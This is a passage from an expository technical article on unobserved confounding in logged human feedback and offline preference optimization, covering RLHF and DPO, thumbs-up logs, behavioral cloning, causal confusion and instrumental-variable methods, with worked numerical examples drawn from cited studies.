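# Unobserved confounding in offline preference optimization and logged human feedback

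## How preference data are logged, and how a hidden cause distorts them

Preference optimization is the stage of training that teaches an already fluent language model to give the answers people prefer. Developers record human reactions to answers and adjust the model to make well-received answers more likely. Training is offline when the model learns only from answers stored before training began. The stored prompts, answers and reactions, which earlier models or people produced, are called logged feedback.

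A log of this kind shows which answers were associated with approval, but a developer wants to know which answers would bring approval if the model gave them to everyone. The two differ when something unrecorded influenced both the answer a user received and the user's opinion of it. Statisticians call this a hidden, or unobserved, confounder. Medicine and economics have dealt with hidden confounders for decades, but work on them in language-model training is recent. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) argued for the claim in their title, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, wrote that they knew of no earlier work in their field on confounding by the traits of individual users, although Lin and colleagues had described a closely related problem for votes and ratings.

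### What a record holds

The standard preference record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the record does not show which of these properties led to the choice.

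Companies can also collect such pairs by showing ordinary users two answers in the product and asking them to choose one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models these users as attentive with some probability and otherwise picking at random. Random picks dilute the measured preference without favoring either answer, so a larger log can compensate for them. A larger log doesn't remove the bias from a confounder, and it makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

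A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. The record contains no rejected alternative, so any comparison must be between answers that different people saw on different occasions. Most people never click either button. Users also react in their next message, and these reactions tend to be negative. In the conversations annotated for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), later turns often contained complaints and seldom praise.

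Reddit upvotes and Amazon star ratings are examples of what Lin and colleagues call direct outcome data, in which each text comes with a number for how a reader responded to it. In early 2024 the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, held thousands of direct outcome datasets but fewer than 50 datasets of paired answers. However, forum readers choose what they read. In an example from Lin and colleagues, people who use hate speech are more likely both to open hateful posts and to rate them well. A developer who uses the votes to train hate speech out of a model will therefore find some of it marked as good.

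Clicks are weaker evidence of preference, since a person clicks on a headline before reading the article. Demonstrations include no judgment of quality. A person writes an answer or performs a task, and the developer assumes the result is good and trains the model to imitate it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for a given prompt. Most preference methods start from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every answer has an unseen score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the better-scored answer wins more often:

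$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether both answers were good or both were poor.

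A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates these scores from the log $\mathcal{D}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the records. The loss falls as the reward model gives chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.

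Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of answers the model writes during training. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This stage is online because the model writes new answers as it trains, but the reward model that scores them has usually been trained on logged data.

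Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the language model, and let $h_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of an answer. The loss, again an average over the records in the log, is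 then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{h_\theta(x,y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Each training step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Both losses use only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, with no information about the person who chose. Both methods therefore fit how often each answer won in the log, and treat that frequency as evidence of quality whatever caused it.

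### When an association is causal

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a garden sprinkler to explain how observed frequencies differ from causal effects. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes more often in some seasons than in others, and the season also affects how much it rains. The slipperiness of the pavement on those days therefore reflects both the sprinkler and the weather. Switching the sprinkler on for ten minutes regardless of the season would give a different result.

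Potential outcomes make the distinction exact. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write $L(x;y,y')$ for the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, where 1 means the first answer and 0 the second. Each person has a value for every possible pair, but the log contains only one of these values per person, and the rest are counterfactual. Three conditions together allow the logged choices to substitute for the counterfactual ones.

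Consistency requires that the recorded choice $L$ be the one the person would make for exactly the recorded material, that is, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$, where capitals denote what actually occurred. It fails if something else on the screen also influenced the choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a feed with many slots, where the response to one item can depend on its neighbours. Similarly, a user might give the fourth answer in a chat a thumbs-down partly because the first three had annoyed them.

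The absence of hidden confounders, also called unconfoundedness, requires that $L(x;y,y')$ be statistically independent of $(X,Y,Y')$. Knowing which answers a person received must not help an analyst predict how that person would judge any given pair. If the log also records the relevant facts about the person, independence only has to hold among people with the same recorded facts.

Overlap, or positivity, requires that every combination have some chance of occurring. No log could contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require every combination of features, such as tone, length or accuracy, to appear. They assume that people's reactions depend on texts only through such features.

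With the original three conditions in place,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']$$

The left side is the share of all people who would choose $y$, and the right side is the share who did choose it among those who saw the pair. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. To check the conditions, an analyst can look for missing combinations in the log, at least among measured features, but cannot establish from the log alone that no hidden confounder exists.

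### A log in which warmth seems to pay

Suppose 2,000 users of a chat service each rate one answer to the same question with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Half the answers have a warm tone and half a plain one. The warm answers get 700 thumbs-up and the plain answers 600, so a model trained on the log will learn to answer warmly.

But the service has some easily pleased users, who approve of every answer, and others who approve of none. The easily pleased users received 700 of the warm answers and 600 of the plain ones, which accounts for every thumbs-up in the log. Changing the tone would not have changed any user's verdict, so the effect of warmth is zero.

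A style setting that the log omits caused the warm answers to reach more of the easily pleased users. Suppose 1,000 users have the setting on, 900 of them easily pleased, and 1,000 have it off, 400 of them easily pleased. Turning the setting on raises the chance of a warm answer from 40% to 60%. The first four rows below show the counts split by setting, and the last two show the counts with both settings combined.

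| Style setting | Tone | Answers | Thumbs-up | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Warm | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| On | Plain | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Off | Warm | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Off | Plain | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Not logged | Warm | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Not logged | Plain | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Logging each user's setting would have allowed an analyst to remove the error. An analyst who knows the setting also knows each answer's propensity, the probability with which the service assigned that tone in that context, and can divide each thumbs-up by it. For warm answers this gives 540/0.6 + 160/0.4 = 1,300 approvals per 2,000 users, or 65%. For plain answers it gives 360/0.4 + 240/0.6 = 1,300, the same rate. This technique, inverse propensity weighting, underlies most methods for learning from logs. If the setting had completely determined the tone, logging it would have revealed the confounding,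 but weighting could not have corrected it. Every user with the setting on would have received a warm answer, so the log would have contained no plain answers to compare within that group, a problem called a failure of overlap.

Training can greatly enlarge the error. If we pair warm answers with plain ones at random and keep only the pairs in which exactly one got a thumbs-up, the warm answer wins with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and loses with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so it wins 61% of the pairs kept. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.28/0.18), or about 0.44. With that gap and a reference policy that is warm half the time, the exact solution above gives a trained model that is warm in 61% of its answers at $\beta = 1$ and in about 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Approval among all users stays at 65% at both values of $\beta$.

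ChatGPT has a style setting of this kind. Users can set warmth to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the option to December 2025. Such a setting can distort a preference log if the developer doesn't store it with each rating and the users who choose more warmth are also more likely to approve of responses.

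A hidden confounder can also reverse a ranking. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) describes a recommender with two items: a popular one that pleases 70% of all users, and a niche one that pleases everyone in a minority and nobody else. If the minority is 40% of users, and the recommender can tell the groups apart and picks the better item for each user 90% of the time, the niche item is shown mostly to users who like it. It then succeeds in 86% of its logged showings, compared with 70% for the popular item, but would succeed in only 40% if shown to everyone. In the paper's simulations with two million records, the standard estimate ranked the wrong item higher until the recommender chose almost at random.

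The log passed the usual diagnostic checks throughout. One check compares the assumed propensities with how often each item appeared. The two must agree when an analyst has estimated the propensities from those same counts. Another check tests whether the weights average to one, and Jeunen and London prove that under these conditions the average is always one. They add that analysts usually leave the assumption of no hidden confounding unstated because the firm doing the analysis normally controls the system that made the log. That reason holds only if the firm has recorded everything its system used.

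### Three faults with one name

A spurious feature is a property of answers that predicts approval in the data without making the answers better. A core feature is one that the intended preference depends on. When a model learns a spurious feature, people tend to call the problem "spurious correlation" without specifying it further. The term covers at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

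The apparent effect of warmth in the example is spurious and comes from hidden confounding. If the service had chosen the tone of each answer by coin toss, the ten-point gap would have disappeared, apart from chance variation.

If the gap had remained after the coin toss, users would really like warmth, and if the developer does not want a model that courts approval by being warm, the fault is rater bias. This bias survives random assignment because it is a true effect of the answer on the rater. AI systems that stand in for human raters have such biases too. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for answers from models similar to the judge. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a judge favours length and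 no unbiased human labels exist, extra judgments only make the biased estimate more precise. Disagreement among raters is a separate problem. Random assignment gives a correct average over people who want different things, but that average may suit few of them.

Poor overlap can occur without a hidden trait or a biased rater. If nearly all the warm answers in a log are also the accurate ones, a model has little evidence of which property earned the approval. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preferences from a fixed rule, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, so there was no confounder. Then they varied the correlation between the two scores in training. On new examples with the same correlation, the reward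 model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On examples where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Some of the gap between the two tests was present at zero correlation, so changing the test examples lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but the gap grew steadily as the correlation increased. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. In this case, the missing information can be obtained by collecting answers that have one property without the other.

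### The sampling condition

Hidden confounding depends heavily on whether a model sampled the logged answer $Y$ from the recorded prompt $X$ alone. If it did, $Y$ is independent of the user's hidden traits $U$ given $X$, because the model computes $Y$ from $X$ and fresh random numbers unrelated to the user. $U$ can then affect $Y$ only through $X$, which is in the log. Among users who sent the same prompt, easily pleased people are therefore no more likely than others to receive a warm reply.

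The same rule holds for any system that chooses actions and logs the results. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) state that there is no unmeasured confounding whenever the recorded context and history include every variable that the logging system used. They rightly list overlap as a separate requirement, since a system can choose from recorded facts alone and still never try some of its options. Douglas and colleagues say that unconfoundedness holds "by construction" when the designer's own policy randomises on the recorded context. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO recipe also meets the condition, because it samples both answers from the reference policy given the prompt. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. Whether those datasets meet the condition depends on how their answers were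 generated.

The condition prevents confounding only in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts can still be confounded, because users write their own prompts and their traits can affect what they write. Theorems about offline training also depend on coverage, the extent to which the stored answers include those that the trained policy will produce, and the condition does not guarantee it. When the condition fails, an analyst may still get some use from the log by assuming a limit on the confounder's strength and computing bounds.

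Unobserved confounding is clearest when people write the responses. *Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) models a decision-maker who sees the full context, picks the best action for it, and leaves part of the context out of the record. A doctor, support agent or forum user writing a reply does much the same, using facts that never reach the dataset.

Unlogged memory or profiles violate the assumption of no unobserved confounding even when a model writes every answer. ChatGPT tailors its responses to what it remembers about the user, and in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new memory system meant to carry more of that context forward (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). If the remembered text entered the model's input but the log contains only the typed question, the logged prompt is not the one the model answered. The style setting in the warm-answer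 example is a small case of this problem, and the fix is to log the whole input.

Frauen and colleagues describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes that model look worse in the log. If the router used only the recorded prompt, the sampling condition still holds, and the error comes from comparing the two models without adjusting for the prompt. A router that also used the user's subscription or account history, without logging it, would break the condition itself.

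Selective rating distorts the log after the service has sent its answer. Suppose the service chooses the tone by coin toss, so that 650 of every 1,000 users in each group are easily pleased and click thumbs-up. The rest are dissatisfied, but half of those who got a warm answer feel it would be rude to click thumbs-down and leave no rating. The warm answers then get 650 thumbs-up from 825 ratings, or 79%, against 65% for the plain ones. The log overstates how well users liked the warm answers, even though tone was assigned at random, because the users who rated them differ from those who rated the plain ones.

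The distortion can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings put its quality at 34% when the recovered figure was 83%. In the paper's simulations, which treat GPT-4's scores on UltraFeedback as the truth, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when Morandi and Viswanathan supplied rough figures for how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without those figures, every version of the correction they tried was off by at least 22 points.

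## Demonstrations by experts who saw more than the learner

Demonstrations contain no ratings that selective feedback could distort, but they can omit the reason for an expert's action. Models usually learn from demonstrations through behavioral cloning, which trains them to predict the expert's next action from the recorded situation. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce written answers, is behavioral cloning with text. Much of the early evidence about behavioral cloning's causal problems comes from simulated driving, games and robots.

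### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates one such problem with two driving models that learn from the same demonstrations. One model receives a camera image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models predict the human's actions accurately, but only the model without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so when it drives, it waits to brake for a light that only its own braking would turn on.

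The extra input hurts because the light reflects what the driver was doing a moment earlier, and a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The light therefore predicts the next action very well in both the training demonstrations and the held-out ones. The error appears only once the model's own actions control the light.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in Grand Theft Auto V, that shows the same pattern. A model that also received the car's recent positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although both figures varied widely. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five standard tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari games among them,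 the action appeared as a digit on the screen. Policies with this addition needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted held-out actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

The log in these tests included the misleading feature, so nothing was hidden. Of the three faults that people call spurious correlation, this is closest to poor overlap, because the demonstrations contain few moments when the brake light and the braking don't match. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, treat it as a shift in the situations the model encounters, while Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, model it as a hidden confounder. In practice, a developer can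 mask a brake light, but masking cannot restore information missing from the log.

De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then use it to find out which inputs to mask. Each of the $n$ inputs either causes the expert's action or is a nuisance, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. A vector $G$ of zeros and ones selects the inputs, and the network learns a policy $\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\, G)$ for randomly drawn $G$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The demonstrations may not be enough to identify the right $G$, because several can predict the expert's actions about equally well.

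An intervention can help determine which causal graph is correct. One option is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. A driver shown a clear road with the brake light on would not brake, which is evidence against every graph in which the light causes braking. The other option is to run the candidate policies and compare their total rewards. A linear score for each input makes it unnecessary to try all $2^n$ graphs.

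In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trials in the environment identified the true causes. After tens of episodes, the reward came close to that of policies without the added input. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which compares the learner's own runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match this on Hopper. Querying the expert also helped on both tasks, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Querying was ineffective on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

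The method also needs inputs that represent causes and nuisances separately. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each number mixed both, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these environments were simplified and that the researchers had inserted the nuisance themselves.

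### A guess mistaken for evidence

When an expert acts on a fact missing from the log, a learner cannot recover that fact by choosing which recorded inputs to use. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows its location $\theta$ and opens that box. The log records the opened box $a$ and its contents, but not $\theta$.

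A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, learns two true things from this log. The expert opens each box half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. If the model now has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the right prediction is 50%. If it picks box 1, a prize is certain when $\theta=1$ and impossible when $\theta=2$, and the two predictions differ in how they weight these cases:

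$$P(\text{prize}\mid a=1) = 1\cdot P(\theta=1\mid a=1) + 0\cdot P(\theta=2\mid a=1) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a=1)) = 1\cdot P(\theta=1) + 0\cdot P(\theta=2) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the first formula, the choice of box changes the probability of each location, which is correct if an informed expert made the choice. In the second, $do(a=1)$ marks an action that somebody imposed without knowing $\theta$, so the probabilities of the locations do not change. Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model applies the first formula to its own actions.

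A model that repeatedly mistakes its own actions for the expert's can become more confident in a wrong guess. In a simulation with five slot-machine arms, the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the loss should make arm 3 a third as plausible as the best arm as it was before, relative to any other arm, because 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A model that treats the pull as the expert's also multiplies by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so arm 3 becomes twice as plausible after a loss. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, such a model settled on a wrong arm. In one of them it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

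More demonstrations do not correct the model. A trainer has to let it act and then show it what the expert would have done at that point. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the log does not contain what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action cannot fill this gap, because it may come from a task in which the prize was elsewhere. The effect is small when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

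The same ambiguity arises in a chat, because a language model receives its own earlier sentences as input in the same form as text written by people who knew the facts. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's output enters a later training corpus, retraining on it will reinforce the model's errors.

### When practice corrects the learner

Swamy and colleagues worked out when a learner can overcome this handicap. In their setting, the hidden fact stays fixed throughout an episode, and the learner can use the episode's whole history. They compare offline cloning with on-policy methods, which train on situations that the learner's own actions produce. Some of these methods need an expert to label the situations, and others need a simulator in which to compare the learner's runs with the expert's.

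One experiment varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong in a version of the five-arm problem. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert under some settings but failed under others that were only slightly different. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first choice and was right a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. Failure was more common with more reliable experts. The factor of 6 above suggests that this is because an offline learner gives more weight to its own first guess when the expert is better.

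Swamy and colleagues bound the average loss per step, relative to the expert, in very long episodes. Let $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ be the long-run error in matching the expert in situations the learner itself creates, and let $H$ be the largest loss the expert can incur while recovering from one mistake. For on-policy methods that learn from expert labels, the average loss is at most $\epsilon_{\text{on}}H$. The bound for offline cloning adds up errors from the whole episode, including the early ones, and they prove that the loss is that large on some problems.

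On-policy training therefore succeeds when the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The history may not reveal a fact that changes at every step and leaves only a brief trace. In a test with a simulated running robot, only the expert knew the target speed, and the learner received a signal showing whether it was above or below that speed. Adding the last five steps of history made the offline clone worse on average, but caused no sharp decline in the learner that an expert corrected during training.

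### Answers that draw on knowledge the model lacks

People who write answers for fine-tuning also know things that the model does not. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give the example "Where is Benedict located?", with the reference answer Hubbard County, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The base model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The prompt does not contain the knowledge behind the reference answer, so the example trains the model to name a specific place whether or not it has grounds to. Several researchers had conjectured that such examples teach models to make up facts.

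Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly, which was the case for 36% of their dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Removing them made almost no difference if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but after 50 passes they clearly hurt performance. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes, while one trained on partly known facts scored about 43% in both cases.

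It is less clear that the model had learned to bluff. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, the model trained on unknown facts was 95.6% accurate with early stopping but 55.8% accurate after 50 passes. This drop suggests that new facts interfered with old ones. Later work also points toward interference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) formulates a "forgetting law", and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links the errors to disrupted attention patterns. The 2025 paper found that adding a few known facts late in training reduced the errors. It also found that even a little new material markedly increased hallucination when every fact of one type was unknown to the model.

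Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of bluffing in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 examples from a crowd-sourced collection of conversations and split each answer into claims. They then quizzed the base model, Qwen3-4B, on the factual claims and deleted about a fifth of those because the model could not recall them consistently. After fine-tuning the model on either the original or the trimmed answers, they asked it for biographies of 500 people. Training on the trimmed answers instead of the originals raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252 and the share of claims supported by evidence from 36.0% to 56.2%.

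The number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, which means much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the other model had made things up. But the rewriting step could turn an answer into a refusal when too little of it remained, so the model may have learned some of its caution from explicit examples of refusal.

Becker and colleagues also tried replacing the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. This removed the human writers' private knowledge but did not help. The supported share was 34.0%, probably because the base model's answers contained errors. None of these experiments tested preference training. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may also introduce new knowledge, but they leave the question to future work.

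### The same fault in a learned reward

Learning a reward from comparisons, instead of copying actions, can lead to the same problems. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the known true reward in simulated robot tasks to generate 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these comparisons and trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

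| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot could score highly by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on, so this is again a problem of overlap.

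In a feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues also withheld information about the food on the spoon from the reward model. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn the task from preferences.

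Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to the resulting behavior. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also penalized the robot for leaving the range of the training data, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but performance got worse. They had to estimate the penalty with a second network, which the robot could also exploit. RLHF can compute its penalty directly from the trained and reference models' probabilities, so this result may not carry over.

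### Instruments and worst cases

Causal confusion remains a problem in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies whose actions depend on the camera angle instead of the instruction. Asking the expert during training is a general but resource-intensive remedy, and nobody has shown that the less intensive fixes for one case transfer to another.

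Some 2025 work on learning from a fixed log uses instrumental variables, a method from economics. An instrument is a recorded source of variation that is related to the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. In imitation, the treatment is the situation and the outcome is the expert's action.

Shao and colleagues use airline prices as an example. An expert sets a profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events, $u_t$, that the log omits. Operating costs unknown to the expert then shift the price by $\varepsilon_t$, so the recorded action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t,u_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $s_t$ the recorded situation. For each recorded history $h_t$ up to time $t$, a clone learns the average price that the expert's policy would set, plus a bias $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t\mid h_t]$, the average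 cost shock given that history. This bias arises because cost shocks persist, so earlier prices help predict the current shock. If shocks $k$ steps apart are independent, however, the older history $h_{t-k}$ does not help predict the current one and can serve as the instrument. The learner then looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}] = 0$, so its errors average to zero whatever the older history was.

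This removes the noise that nobody saw, but it cannot fully replace the expert's private knowledge. Shao and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps the learner falls short of the expert by at most $T^2(c\,e\,\nu_k + 2\delta)$. Here $e$ is the fitting error, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\nu_k$ grows with $k$ as the instrument weakens. $\delta$ represents the private knowledge that the history does not reveal, and it remains even when the fit is perfect. In a simulation of ticket pricing with 40 demonstrations, plain cloning earned little more than random pricing, while the new method came closest to the expert. By $k = 20$, the new method did about as well as an older instrument method that ignores the expert's private knowledge.

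The method assumes that the noise is added to the action and that the analyst knows $k$ or an upper limit on it, which the data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues concede that the additive assumption often fails in healthcare. It fits written answers even less well, because an answer is not a number with noise added. Instruments for text rewards therefore need some other source of variation.

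*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) aims to find a valid instrument from the data. An earlier method used the immediately preceding situation as the instrument, which fails if a disturbance lasts longer than that method assumes. The new test fits a policy using a situation from further back as a candidate instrument, then checks whether the remaining errors are independent of that candidate. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, every candidate passes, valid or not, so the test relies on further assumptions about the noise. In simulations it eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time. The full method also beat plain cloning when there was no confounding, so some of its lead in the confounded tests probably comes from something other than correcting for confounding.

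Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the worst case without using an instrument. In their Pong example, the demonstrator can see the opponent, but the log masks that part of the screen. The demonstrator hits the ball to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the log than they are. The log includes rewards, and the method uses the recorded result for the action the demonstrator took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation.

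Averaging this over the log gives a lower bound on the reward each action would earn. The method outperformed standard deep Q-learning, which uses the recorded results without correcting for confounding, in all twelve Atari games tested. But the bound is lowest for actions the demonstrator rarely took, so the learner may pass over good ones.

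## Forum votes and headline clicks

Votes and clicks usually concern text that people wrote, so a log of them fails the sampling condition. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) tested what language models learn from such logs. One experiment used votes on a question-and-answer site. Another used headlines that a publisher had compared in randomised tests. Those tests measured each headline's effect, so Loghmani could use the results to check a model trained on plain click records.

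### The Monday experiment

On Academia Stack Exchange, people ask questions about university life and readers vote on the answers. Answers posted on Mondays have markedly higher average scores than answers posted on Fridays. Question scores and view counts follow the same weekly pattern, so Loghmani thinks heavier traffic, which brings more votes, is a likelier cause than better writers being active on Mondays. The dataset has no view counts for individual answers, so this explanation can't be checked directly.

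In 2021, researchers at Anthropic used Stack Exchange scores for a first stage of preference training, followed by a stage with human feedback. Loghmani asked what happens without the second stage. Loghmani dropped long answers and questions with only one answer, which left 33,194 answers, 4,937 of them from a Monday, and then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each Monday answer. No voter had seen the phrase, so it could not have affected the votes.

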